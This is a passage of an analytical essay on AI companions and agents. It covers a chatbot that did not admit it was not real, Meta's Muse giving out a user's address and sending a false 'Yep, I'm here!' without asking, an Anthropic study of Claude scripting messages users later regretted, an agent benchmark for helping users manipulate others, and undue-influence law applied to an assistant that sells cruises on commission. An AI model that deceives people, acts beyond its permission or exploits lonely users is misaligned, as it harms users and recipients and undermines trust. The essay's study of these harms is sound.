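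Meta's rules didn't require the chatbot to tell him the truth when he asked whether Billie was real. Doing so might not have worked, but it was the simplest safeguard available, because it needed no booking system, tracking or message to his family.

### The report of a $10,000 virtual girlfriend

*The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions another attached user, an anonymous woman's husband who had paid $10,000 inside an app for the company of a virtual girlfriend. The paper gives the case one sentence and cites a BBC article from October 2024.

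The Day After AI's *Digital Infidelity* repeats a similar story from the British tabloid The Sun, which took it from Reddit. In this version, a 33-year-old woman found that her husband had spent more than $9,800 over four months on gifts, including lingerie and shoes, for an AI character called Sofia Lopez. He first blamed a phishing scam, then said she was a character in a video game. The sums are similar, so both accounts may describe the same couple, but nothing in them establishes that.

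Neither account names the husband, quotes a bank statement or reports a reply from the company that took his money. Figueroa calls the case "widely covered", but the coverage adds little evidence if every article relies on one anonymous post. The Wongbandue case is far better documented, with named relatives, a transcript and a death certificate. In the husband's case, we don't know what the chatbot wrote, so we can't tell whether it pressed him to spend or he simply enjoyed buying it presents.

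The story is still believable. $9,800 over four months is about $2,450 a month, slightly more than the widow's cruise cost. If he made many small purchases, as people often do inside apps, an approval request before each one would have shown him a modest amount he was happy to pay. A monthly total might have worried him more, and his wife might have noticed it sooner.

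## Messages written by an AI and sent in the user's name

A spending limit wouldn't stop an AI from sending messages, which usually cost nothing, and the recipient may never have chosen to deal with an AI. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews gadgets in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without his knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, which wasn't true. Meta says Muse asks before it sends an email, but it didn't ask Robb before sending these messages.

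The two men later made amends, and Meta contacted Robb about what had gone wrong. The episode was a privacy failure, as *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) treats it, but Muse also made a false statement in Robb's name, and a stranger standing outside in the dark relied on it.

Robb was trying Muse as an experiment and had no emotional tie to it. The best evidence about more personal messages comes from people who asked a chatbot what to write to a partner or relative.

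### How the Claude study worked

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team used Clio, a system in which AI models read the conversations and people see only summaries.

A small model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as coding help, and those in which the user seemed malicious, which left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each one on several scales from "none" to "severe" and described what the user and Claude had done. The software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The summaries contain sample phrases but no word-for-word quotations, so a phrase the study attributes to users may be a paraphrase.

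The ratings cover three kinds of distortion. Suppose a man asks Claude about a cold text from his wife. Reality distortion occurs if Claude tells him she is certainly having an affair and he believes it without good evidence. Value judgment distortion occurs if he lets Claude decide that she is "toxic" and that he owes her nothing, instead of working out for himself what a husband owes. Action distortion occurs if he sends her a harsh message that Claude wrote, although he cares about being patient with her.

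A transcript rarely shows what the man values or what he did next, so the study mostly measures "potential", meaning whether the conversation was of a kind that could produce a distortion. The researchers compare this with a doctor, who has such potential with every patient because she is the expert and controls the treatment, even if she never misuses that position.

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating as that person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, though it did worse than average on action distortion. The first filter also lost about 12% of the conversations that mattered most. The rates are good enough to tell one in a hundred from one in a thousand, but not to tell apart much smaller differences.

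### How common the distortions were

Anthropic, in its own summary of the study, gives these approximate rates:

| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The exact rate of severe reality distortion is 0.076%, or 760 in every million conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 cases a day.

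Action distortion was the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common at the other two. This is partly because a severe rating requires the user to hand over many decisions in different parts of life, so a woman who lets Claude write one disastrous letter to her sister wouldn't qualify. The moderate rate, almost 9,000 per million conversations, is a better guide to how many people let an AI do things that matter to them, though most of those conversations may have turned out well.

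About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

The researchers also looked for four "amplifying factors", which don't distort anything by themselves but might make distortion more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment appeared in 1 in 1,200, and severe reliance, where the user seemed unable to get through the day without the AI, in 1 in 2,500. The user treated Claude as a supreme authority in about 1 in 3,900, sometimes calling it "Master" and asking permission to eat or sleep. Most attached users were attached to Claude itself rather than to a character they had invented, and they most often used it as a substitute therapist.

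All four factors were associated with more distortion. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, attachment and deference to authority had the strongest links to signs that a distortion had happened. This is the closest the study comes to showing that attached users act on what an assistant tells them. However, the same model rated both the factors and the signs of distortion from the same text. Attached users may also talk for longer and report back more, which would make their actions easier to detect even if they acted no more often than other users.

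### Ratings and the trend over time

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or down, which shares it with Anthropic. The company keeps these conversations for longer, so the researchers used more than 500,000 of them to look for a trend between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Two new Claude models came out at about the same time, but the increase was too gradual for the releases to explain all of it. Personal topics also became more common, though the rates rose within those topics too. Another possibility is that people who used to complain about simple errors had fewer to report, so emotional conversations made up more of the sample.

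Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values. That drop is partly a result of the method, because regret was one of the signs used to classify these conversations. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, presumably because they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

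A man may rate a draft message to his wife highly before she has read it, and a company that trains its assistant on such ratings would reward the draft. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to invite bad behaviour. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. So the scoring model didn't favour these replies the way users apparently did, but it wouldn't have corrected the problem either.

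### Messages that people regretted

Claude most often took over people's actions by writing complete scripts, usually for personal relationships. In one group of conversations, users came back 50 to 100 times or more for the next text to send to a romantic interest. Claude supplied the wording, emojis and timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The users sent the texts with few or no changes.

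In another group of about 50 cases, people sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through, and then regretted sending them. Some said "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Some were blocked or rejected, and some quarrels got worse.

The study found signs of an action that went against the user's values in 180 per million conversations. Slightly fewer conversations had severe potential for action distortion, so some of the harm probably came from conversations that seemed only moderately worrying.

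The true number of regretted messages could be much higher, because the study counts a case only if the user complained in the same conversation. A user whose sister stopped speaking to her over a message may never have reopened the chat to complain. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study has no comparison group of such people. Someone whose apology fails has a reason to blame the assistant that helped write it. The researchers could check the study's classifier on only a handful of confirmed cases.

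These users had generally asked for the messages. Anthropic stresses that they sought scripts and verdicts and rarely pushed back, while Claude went along with them. This pattern differs from the controlled experiments in which an AI had a hidden goal, and it means that people can send messages they don't mean even when no advertiser is involved.

### When the assistant sends the message itself

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and a chatbot has drafted a reply. She has to copy it, open the chat with her sister, paste it and press send. In that chat she sees the last few messages, perhaps including a kind one from Sunday. The draft may look harsher there than it did in her conversation with the chatbot, which was on her side. She may change a phrase because she would never say "boundaries", and then want to change the rest.

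Nobody designed these steps as a safeguard, and they aren't a strong one. As far as the summaries show, the people who regretted their messages had sent them by hand. But we don't know how many others stopped before sending theirs, because unsent messages leave little evidence.

As with the widow's cruise, an assistant with access to her messages could replace all these steps with one approval request. If the request showed the full text, she could still reread the draft, but only in the conversation where the assistant had just called it firm and fair. If she had given the assistant standing permission to send family messages, she might not see the draft at all.

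An agent that can schedule messages also changes what happens when a user waits before sending one. If Claude only advises him to wait three hours, he has to remember to send the message, and he might have calmed down by then. If an agent schedules it, the message goes out unless he cancels it, even if he has fallen asleep or been distracted.

An agent that can send messages itself can also repeat a mistake many times. *AI Agent Goes Rogue*, a Bloomberg Law report from February 2026, describes how Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to iMessage. The agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts. This was a crude malfunction that involved no emotional influence, but a person pasting texts by hand would have sent far fewer messages.

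Drafting with an AI can also give users time to calm down before they reply. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026) examined 131 public posts, videos and articles about using AI in romantic communication. Some people ran an angry draft through ChatGPT first because they didn't want to make a fight worse, and one said it helped them settle down before answering. An assistant that can send messages could do this equally well, but it would need to treat "yes, that's better" as a comment on the draft and not as an instruction to send it.

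### The people who receive the messages

The user's sister, who receives the messages, hasn't agreed to this arrangement. She can't change the assistant's settings or see its log. If the assistant misrepresents the user to her, she may not find out for months.

The recipient of an AI-written message probably won't suspect that an AI was involved. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found in experiments that, unless somebody raised the possibility of AI, readers judged senders almost exactly as they judged people known to have written their own messages. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), which used imagined apologies and accusations, found that people learn less about a sender's moral character from a message labelled as AI-assisted. A sender who wants forgiveness therefore has a reason not to mention the AI.

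The readers have a point, because an apology is partly evidence that the sender has thought about what he did. If a husband spent ten seconds having an AI write it, his wife may take him back because of an effort he never made. One woman in the material collected by Wang and Luppi learned that ChatGPT had written every card her husband had given her and months of his apologies. Others described feeling tricked. Angry reactions far outnumbered kind ones, though the researchers had searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which would mostly find people with a grievance.

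An AI can help with a message without deceiving the recipient. Wang and Luppi distinguish an AI that fixes spelling from one that interprets the other person and proposes what to say and why. When the second kind of help is hidden, they call the result a "covert triad", a three-way relationship that one partner believes is between two people.

A husband who uses ChatGPT to write his apologies has at least read his wife's complaint, but an agent that replies by itself could answer messages the user has never seen. Suppose the widow's sister writes that she is having a biopsy on Thursday, and the assistant sends a warm reply and files the message. The sister now believes the widow knows, and when Thursday passes without a call, she may conclude that the widow doesn't care.

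The recipient also loses control over her own words. One writer uploaded the full chat history of her relationship for ChatGPT to assess, and it told her that her boyfriend was the better communicator. A participant in a study that Wang and Luppi cite refused to paste in a partner's messages because "it's also their texts". Having to paste messages in gives people a chance to consider this, but an assistant connected to an inbox already has them. According to internal company posts described in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), Muse got into encrypted personal messages and sent users chats apparently meant for other people. The people who wrote those messages may not have used Muse.

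Disclosure would help only somewhat. Wang and Luppi cite an experiment in which a brief admission by the sender made up for only part of the lost trust. And if the message is labeled "written with AI", the sister knows how it was written but has no choice about it unless she can also ask to hear from the widow directly.

### Help with manipulating another person

The Claude study left out users with malicious aims. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) introduces a test focused on those users. It measures whether an agent will help its user manipulate someone else, but not whether the agent influences the user.

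The test has 110 requests. In half of them, the user wants to exploit someone, for example by keeping a person emotionally hooked, maintaining a false identity or making an urgent plea for money feel reasonable. In the other half, the user may be the victim and wants help spotting warning signs or setting limits. A good agent should refuse the first group and help with the second, although both contain much the same vocabulary. The requests range from open manipulation to long schemes in which each step looks like ordinary relationship advice.

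The researchers tested only one agent, OpenClaw, running on Meta's small Llama 3.2 model with simulated tools and no internet access. According to an AI judge, OpenClaw gave harmful help with 38 of the 55 exploitative requests (69%). Adding a general safety instruction reduced this to 60%. Only one of the 55 replies to possible victims was harmful.

The 69% figure depends heavily on the judge, as a second, newer AI judge put it at 36%. Three people who labelled 60 of the replies agreed about harmfulness 81% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance. It is hard to tell whether a tip for "regaining control of the conversation" is manipulation or ordinary bad advice. The model tested is also far weaker than those behind Muse and Dots, so the result is weak evidence about them.

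In the proposed safeguard, a separate model checks each reply before the user sees it. It scores the reply for harmful help and looks for tactics such as isolating someone or preparing them for a request for money. If the score is too high, the system replaces the reply with a short refusal and a suggestion to communicate honestly. Harmful replies fell to zero by the first judge's scores, but this was close to guaranteed because the same scores triggered the check. The second judge also found no harmful replies, which is better evidence.

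In the main test, the researchers gave the check information about which requests came from would-be manipulators. Without that information, the check still worked, but it also blocked a reply to someone asking whether a chat partner was manipulating them. That mistake could matter a lot to someone seeking help.

Tan and colleagues haven't yet tried the check on messages that an agent sends or on what it stores in memory, which are harder cases. "Thinking of you, hope the scan went well" is a kind message, and a filter that checks only that message would have no reason to block it. But it becomes part of a fraud if the agent sends messages like it every morning to a lonely man whom its user plans to ask for money later.

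### People who struggle to write

Many people want this help for decent reasons. A user quoted by Wang and Luppi knew he was sorry but couldn't say so without sounding defensive. People with dyslexia or language difficulties after a stroke may have the same trouble with every message they write. One couple who kept arguing about chores asked ChatGPT to explain each of them to the other aloud, and the woman said it helped because neither had to be the bad guy. Neither was deceived, because both knew they were listening to an AI.

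People may also learn from the help. In the interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half the participants said AI had improved their relationships, while the other half noticed little or no effect. Those who reported improvement tended to use AI less over time. Some felt they had learned to manage without it, and others were wary of relying on it too much. One man said he had never been able to pick up on hints and credited AI with getting him a girlfriend. These are self-reports, and the participants' partners might describe things differently.

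Opinions were already divided before agents could send messages. Participants in *Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?* (2024) liked having support at any hour, but some felt that emotions should be left to humans.

Nearly all of these benefits come from drafting. A man who can't find the words to apologise is helped by a draft even if the assistant doesn't send it, and he may learn more if he has to read it first. Automatic sending mainly saves time, which is useful for rescheduling a dentist's appointment but is a poor reason to let an assistant reply to his wife.

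For some people, though, sending the message is the hard part. A woman may have written a dozen messages telling a violent former partner not to contact her again, and deleted them all. If she asks an assistant to send the next one, the pause before sending that protects other people would only give her another chance to lose her nerve. She has chosen the words, and he has very little claim to know who helped her.

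## Undue influence in court and how it would apply to an AI assistant

For more than two hundred years, English courts have heard from people who agreed to something and later felt that the decision was never really theirs. The courts call this undue influence and can set aside the resulting gift or contract. No court appears to have applied the doctrine to an AI system yet, but judges developed it for relationships rather like the widow's with her assistant, in which a person confides in an adviser who can influence them without making threats.

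### A gift to a sisterhood

In the 1870s, a Miss Allcard belonged to the Sisters of the Poor, a Protestant religious order, and had taken vows of poverty and obedience. Three days after becoming a member, she made a will leaving everything to the lady superior, Miss Skinner. She later handed over railway stock too. After leaving the order, she sued to get her money back, and *Allcard v Skinner* (1887) became the leading case on gifts made under spiritual authority.

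She lost at trial and again on appeal, for different reasons. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that the trial judge considered her a free agent. She was unusually intelligent, had taken good (though not legal) advice, and had spent years signing cheques to carry out the gift. The Court of Appeal disagreed that she was a free agent. However clever she was, she had promised to obey the woman who received the money, and the order's rules discouraged her from asking outsiders for their opinions. The influence came from her training, her vows and the rules, and nobody had bullied her. This is helpful for thinking about software because it means a court doesn't have to find that anyone set out to manipulate the user.

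But she had waited too long to claim the money back. CAUL OER Collective's *Undue influence*, an Australian textbook chapter, quotes Lord Justice Lindley on the delay. In 1880 her solicitor had remarked that the sum was too large to leave behind without asking for it, but she preferred not to trouble about it. She made her claim about six years after the influence ended, and Lindley held that ignorance of one's rights is no excuse for someone who chose not to ask about them. Even a prompt claim would have recovered only what the order still had, because it had spent some of the money as she wished.

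Two Australian cases are closer to the widow's situation. In *Johnson v Buttress* (1936), a widower with little understanding of business relied on a friend of his late wife for emotional and financial support, and he transferred his land to her. His son had the transfer set aside. In *Louth v Diprose* (1992), a solicitor bought a house for a woman he was infatuated with, who didn't return his feelings. The court applied a related doctrine, unconscionable conduct, and treated his emotional dependence as a special disadvantage that she had knowingly exploited. So courts can take a one-sided attachment into account even when the attached person is a competent professional.

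### The facts that shift the burden of proof

The leading modern authority is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), usually called *Etridge (No 2)*. It combined eight cases in which wives had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts and later said their husbands had pressured or misled them. Mrs Etridge lost, and Lord Nicholls used his judgment to restate the whole doctrine.

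He described two ways of abusing influence. One is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. Lawyers call this actual undue influence, and the person complaining must prove that the other side had influence, used it improperly and so brought about the transaction. She doesn't have to prove that it was a bad deal. The other way involves no pressure. Someone trusted to look after another person's interests quietly puts his own first.

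That kind of abuse is hard to prove because it leaves so little trace, so the courts help the claimant. She has to establish two facts:

- She placed trust and confidence in the other party, usually over her finances, or he had gained ascendancy over her.
- The transaction calls for an explanation, because the relationship doesn't readily account for it.

If she proves both, the court can infer that he abused her trust unless he produces evidence that he didn't. Lawyers call this presumed undue influence, though the presumption only determines who has to give an explanation. Lord Clyde, another of the judges, disliked the label because by the end of a trial the court will have found whether there was undue influence.

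The law presumes influence in some relationships, including parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, so the claimant needn't prove that she trusted the other party. Husband and wife aren't included, since a wife may have ordinary reasons to benefit her husband. In other relationships, a claimant can still prove trust from the facts. Lord Nicholls said that the principle also covers dependence, vulnerability and domination, and that no single word fully describes it.

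Without the need for an explanation, Lord Nicholls wrote, courts would absurdly have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent. He returned to Lindley's test in *Allcard*, under which a court considers whether the gift is too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. Courts require a better explanation when the deal is worse for the vulnerable person.

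### When the other party to the contract did nothing wrong

In these cases the husband had applied the pressure, but the wife's contract was with the bank. Until *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* in 1993, she could generally escape it only if the bank knew what he had done. *Etridge* later simplified the rule that *O'Brien* introduced. The law now puts a bank "on inquiry" whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, or whenever the relationship between guarantor and debtor isn't commercial. Before *Etridge*, a court had extended the idea to a junior employee who put up her flat and guaranteed her employer's overdraft without limit.

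Despite the name, the bank only has to take reasonable steps to make sure the wife understands the risk. It doesn't have to inquire into the marriage, because the House of Lords thought that questioning every wife about her husband's behaviour would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive. If the bank doesn't take those steps, the court treats it as knowing about any undue influence, and she can have the guarantee set aside.

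In practice banks rely on a solicitor. The bank must write to the wife directly, explain why it wants her to have advice, ask her to choose the solicitor, and send him the financial details. He then has to cover at least four things with her:

1. what the documents are and what they could do to her, including the loss of her home or bankruptcy;
2. how serious the risk is, given the amount of the debt, her own means and the bank's power to change the terms;
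3. that she has a choice, and that it is hers alone;
4. whether she wants to go ahead, or would rather he negotiated better terms.

The solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and avoid jargon. He can't veto the deal merely because it is unwise, but he should stop acting if she is obviously being grievously wronged. Lord Nicholls admitted that a person can understand a transaction perfectly and still agree to it under someone's influence. The procedure therefore works well when the wife lacks information, but only partly protects her when she isn't deciding freely.

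The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) shows how firmly the courts have held to a simple test for when a lender is put on inquiry. Catherine Waller-Edwards owned her home outright and had substantial savings, but was emotionally vulnerable when she began a relationship with Mr Bishop. He persuaded her to exchange the home and savings for a property he was building. They later took out a joint loan of £384,000 on it, and the bank understood that £39,500 of this would pay off his car loan and credit card. Three lower courts held that the bank was not on inquiry because this was joint borrowing. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a lender is on inquiry if more than a trivial part of a joint loan pays off only one partner's debts. Here that part was about a tenth. The rule means that lenders don't have to assess the relationship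 and judges don't have to decide afterwards whether a lender should have done so.

### Two tests from California

On 10 June 1964, police in California arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity. After he had gone forty hours without sleep, the district superintendent and his headteacher came to his flat. They said they had his interests at heart, that there was no time to consult a lawyer, and that if he didn't resign at once, they would dismiss him and publicise the arrest. He signed a resignation. The charges were dropped the following month, but the district wouldn't take him back.

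In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal found no duress, because the district was entitled to start dismissal proceedings, and no properly pleaded fraud. It let Odorizzi, the teacher, pursue a claim of undue influence, ruling that his allegations would be enough if true but not deciding whether they were. The court described undue influence as "overpersuasion" and looked for a mismatch between one side's weakness and the other side's pressure. The weakness can be temporary, and no relationship of trust is required. The court listed seven signs that usually accompany such pressure and said that several of them together may show that it was excessive.

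One of its examples is *Fyan v. McNutt* (1934), in which an estate agent and four companions woke a Michigan landowner at 1 a.m., almost the same hour as the widow's conversation, to get her to sign an agreement paying him a 5% commission. He told her the scheme would collapse if she waited until morning. The court refused to enforce the agreement. In another, *Moore v. Moore*, a dead man's family persuaded his pregnant widow to sign away her share of his estate two days after the funeral. The judges could see no reason for the hurry except that she would be easier to persuade before she recovered.

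The opinion also limits what counts as undue influence, so people are still bound by most of the bargains they regret. For example, a woman who buys a dress on impulse has no legal right to return it just because the saleswoman "used all her wiles".

California has had a second, statutory test since 2014, in section 15610.70 of its Welfare and Institutions Code. Lake County News' *Estate planning financial elder abuse and undue influence* gives the definition: excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will "and results in inequity". Quinn and Heisler (2019), in *Undue Influence*, trace it to a 2010 study that found the same four themes in case law and in social work. The statute turned these themes into four factors for courts to consider: the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the tactics used, and the fairness of the result. An unfair result alone doesn't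 prove undue influence. The tactics include affection as well as intimidation. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, they also include haste, secrecy, claims of expertise, and changes made at inappropriate times.

The test applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Counsel Stack's *California § 15610.70* places it in the state's law on the abuse of elders and dependent adults, and FindLaw's *California Code, Probate Code* extends it to wills and estates. Quinn and Heisler note that ordinary contract disputes still use a definition from 1872. A 78-year-old widow in California could therefore rely on the newer law, but the 45-year-old accountant who didn't want the cookery weekend could not.

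### The cruise under each test

Suppose the widow, or her sister, asks a court to undo the $2,400 cruise that her assistant proposed at 11 p.m.

She would probably establish trust under *Etridge*, because she confides in the assistant every night and has given it access to her card and inbox. The provider could answer that she trusts it with her feelings but not her finances. That distinction is weak when the same assistant handles both, and Mr Buttress also relied on his friend for both.

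It would be much harder to show that the cruise calls for an explanation, since many retired people go on cruises. If she has $400,000 in savings and sails every spring, a $2,400 purchase is more like a Christmas present than Miss Allcard's railway stock. If she lives on a small pension, is afraid of the sea and already has a cruise booked for the same week, a judge would want to know how the purchase came about. The doctrine would be more useful against a year of such purchases than against one, if the court considered them together.

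If she did establish both facts, the provider would have to explain itself. Its records would show whether she had asked about fares or the system had chosen a time when she was lonely to bring them up. Evidence that it chose the time this way would be close to direct proof that the provider took advantage of her, and she might win even if the cruise was fairly priced. Shifting the burden matters more here than it did between husbands and wives, because she can't see the records, while both spouses were present for their conversations.

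Under *Allcard*, she can lose her claim by waiting too long. While she still talks to the assistant every evening, a court might hold that its influence continues and not count the delay against her. Once she stops, she should bring her claim quickly. *Allcard* also shows that there may be little left to recover, since a cruise she has already taken can't be returned.

The signs from *Odorizzi* fit her case badly:

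| Sign of overpersuasion | The widow's cruise |
|---|---|
| Unusual or inappropriate time | Partly: it was 11 p.m., but she talks to the assistant at that hour every night |
| Unusual place | No: she was at home, where people often shop |
| Insistence on finishing at once | No: the assistant made one suggestion |
| Extreme emphasis on the cost of delay | No, unless it added that only two cabins were left |
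| Several persuaders against one person | No: there was only one assistant |
| No third-party adviser | Yes: she was alone |
| Statements that there is no time for advice | No |

One and a half of the seven signs would rarely be enough. The list describes high-pressure selling, with strangers crowding into a flat, and a trusted companion can persuade someone without it. Her best argument would be *Moore*, because choosing a moment for its effect on a grieving or lonely person is unfair even when the seller is polite. She has the weakness that the court requires, but there is little evidence of pressure on these facts.

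The Californian statute fits her case better. She is plainly vulnerable because she is old, has memory problems and depends on the assistant. The assistant's authority is informal, but it has become her adviser on most things, and both *Etridge* and the statute allow for influence without a professional title. Its tactics could include affection, the late hour, claiming to have compared every cruise on the market, and not mentioning the commission. The fairness of the result depends on whether the trip suits her and how it compares with what she normally does. She would have a respectable case on the first three factors, but a poor one on fairness if the cruise was reasonable and sold at the usual price. In that event she would probably lose, because the definition requires inequity.

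That is arguably the right outcome. If she gets a good cruise at a fair price, she has lost little except the chance to decide in better conditions. But it means undue influence would apply to assistants that sell lonely people bad or extravagant things, and usually not to those that sell them reasonable things at fair prices.

### Who is bound when an assistant buys something

A contract must exist before anyone can set it aside. Most American states decide whether one exists using the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law written long before assistants could shop. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's guide, reports that every state except New York has adopted it.

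The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Section 14 allows two such programs to make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. This wording appears in the Texas version, Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 322.014*, and in Maine Legislature's *§9414. Automated transaction*. A person can also make a contract by dealing with a program, if she takes an action she was free to refuse and has reason to know that it will complete the transaction.

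So if the widow's assistant books through the cruise line's automated system, neither side can object that no human looked at the order. Another section attributes an electronic act to a person if it was that person's act, which generally includes acts done through a program. The contract is almost certainly hers if she approved the booking, and probably still hers if the assistant relied on a standing permission she gave. The provider does not become a party merely by running the software.

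The law is less certain when an assistant goes beyond its instructions. For example, the journalist whose agent bought eggs had only asked it to find them. With a human agent, a court would ask what the journalist had authorised and what the shop could reasonably believe he had authorised. The Act doesn't make software an agent in that older legal sense, so a court would have to decide how far to apply the same rules.

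The rule on errors wouldn't help him much. West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error* lets an individual escape the effect of a mistake she herself made in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must also report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have benefited from it. The rule is meant for someone like a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page. In the egg purchase, the buyer's own software made the mistake. The widow made no mistake of this kind, because she meant to say yes when she said it.

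She can still claim undue influence. The Act makes automated contracts as valid as ordinary ones, and courts can set aside ordinary contracts for undue influence.

### Obstacles to a claim against the provider

The assistant can't be a defendant, because software isn't a legal person. It can't own the commission or obey a court order. *Odorizzi* also refers to one mind's supremacy over another, and a provider could argue that a program has no mind. That seems a weak defence, because companies have always acted through letters, scripts and salespeople, and a court would ask whose instrument the assistant was. The doctrine mainly concerns how the customer's intention came about, which depends on her state of mind, not the software's. In *Allcard*, the influence came largely from a set of rules.

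A better defence is that nobody at the company knew about the sale. The system may make millions of suggestions a day, and no employee chose this one. In the older cases, the person with influence knew he was using it. But a company that designs an assistant to be confided in, connects it to a payment card and takes a share of each sale should expect lonely people to buy things. California's elder-abuse law may not require more knowledge than that. According to the Dolan Law Firm, which represents victims, the law covers any "person or entity" that takes an older person's property by undue influence, or assists in taking it. The entity must have known, or should have known, that its conduct was likely to be harmful. A log of customers cancelling cruises the morning after buying them would be good evidence that the provider should have known.

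Even then the widow would have a problem with the cruise line, which has most of the money. It sold an ordinary cruise at an ordinary price and may know nothing about her evenings with the assistant. The trial judge in *Allcard* thought that even innocent holders of a tainted gift must return it, but a cruise line gives something in exchange. The rule in *Etridge* doesn't easily apply either. Guarantees are suspicious on their face because the guarantor gets nothing for taking on the debt, whereas the widow gets a cruise. A court could extend the rule to merchants that pay commission to relationship-like assistants, on the ground that they know how the sale came about, but that would be a considerable extension. She might do better to treat the provider as the cruise line's salesman, which would make the cruise line responsible for the provider's methods.

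Otherwise she can pursue the provider alone. If its commission was 10%, recovering it would get her $240, though she could seek the rest as damages through an elder-abuse claim.

Few people would sue over $2,400, which a lawyer charging $300 an hour would use up in a day. Small-claims courts are cheaper, but a customer would still have to prove how a system she can't inspect had influenced her. Figueroa points out that losses from advertising inside companion chats look trivial individually but add up to a significant total. If 10,000 customers each bought one cruise they didn't want, the provider would earn $2.4 million in commission and might never face a serious claim. Group actions don't easily solve this, because undue influence depends on each person's relationship and circumstances.

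The terms of service may be the biggest practical barrier to a claim. A provider can write that users are responsible for whatever their assistant buys, and that they must take disputes to private arbitration individually. The first term shouldn't defeat a claim of undue influence, since accepting it in March doesn't show that the widow chose freely in November. The parties also can't waive the error rule in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*. The doctrine would still apply in arbitration, but out of public view, so an arbitrator might refund her in full without others in her position learning of it.

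### What courts have decided so far

The lawsuits against companion apps have mostly concerned death and injury, and they haven't produced much law on influence. In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Huntington found that injured people were starting to bring claims but that there was no case law yet. The suit that a 14-year-old boy's mother brought against Character.AI set no precedent either. Figueroa reports that the two sides reached a settlement in principle in January 2026, before any final ruling on the merits. Nobody in that case asked a judge to undo a purchase. Smaller disputes over purchases may also have ended in refunds, which set no precedent.

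### Family law and fiduciary duties

Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, thinks consumer protection and ordinary injury claims are useful but don't account for users' attachment. Family law already deals with attachment and the exploitation it allows. It supports good relationships and intervenes in abusive ones, often by correcting an imbalance of power. She would apply the same approach to the imbalance between users and technology companies, and consider licensing for chatbots sold as therapists, since human therapists need a licence.

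Huntington answers the objection that adults' relationships are their own business by arguing that their privacy is largely a myth, because the law regulates relationships constantly. To the objection that an assistant isn't a spouse, she replies that what matters is how users experience the relationship. Her arguments are convincing as a reason to regulate, but they help the widow less. Huntington herself observes that people accept rules protecting children more readily than rules protecting adults, and family law has no ready-made procedure for reversing a purchase like the widow's cruise.

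A fiduciary duty would be more direct. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a solicitor, must put the other person's interests ahead of his own. In *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, DiPaola and Calo include fiduciary duties and duties of loyalty among their possible remedies. If a provider owed the widow such a duty, a hidden commission could be a breach even if the cruise was good, and she wouldn't have to show that anything had overcome her will.

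The provider depends on those commissions, so a strict duty of loyalty might end the business, while a loose one would have no practical effect. But solicitors also make a living from their clients, and *Etridge* even allows one solicitor to act for both husband and wife. The House of Lords accepted this because separate solicitors cost more, on condition that the solicitor considers only the wife's interests when advising her and withdraws if there is a real conflict. The comparison works for a provider that charges a flat subscription, but it works badly for one that earns $240 if the user says yes and nothing if she says no, because that provider has a conflict every time. A workable duty of loyalty would therefore have to cover how the provider is paid.

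### Product liability

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective design. This helps a lawyer suing an AI company because she doesn't need to find anyone who meant to exploit the user, so it doesn't matter that no employee knew about the sale. She can instead ask whether a safer design was available, such as one that never proposes purchases in the middle of a conversation about grief.

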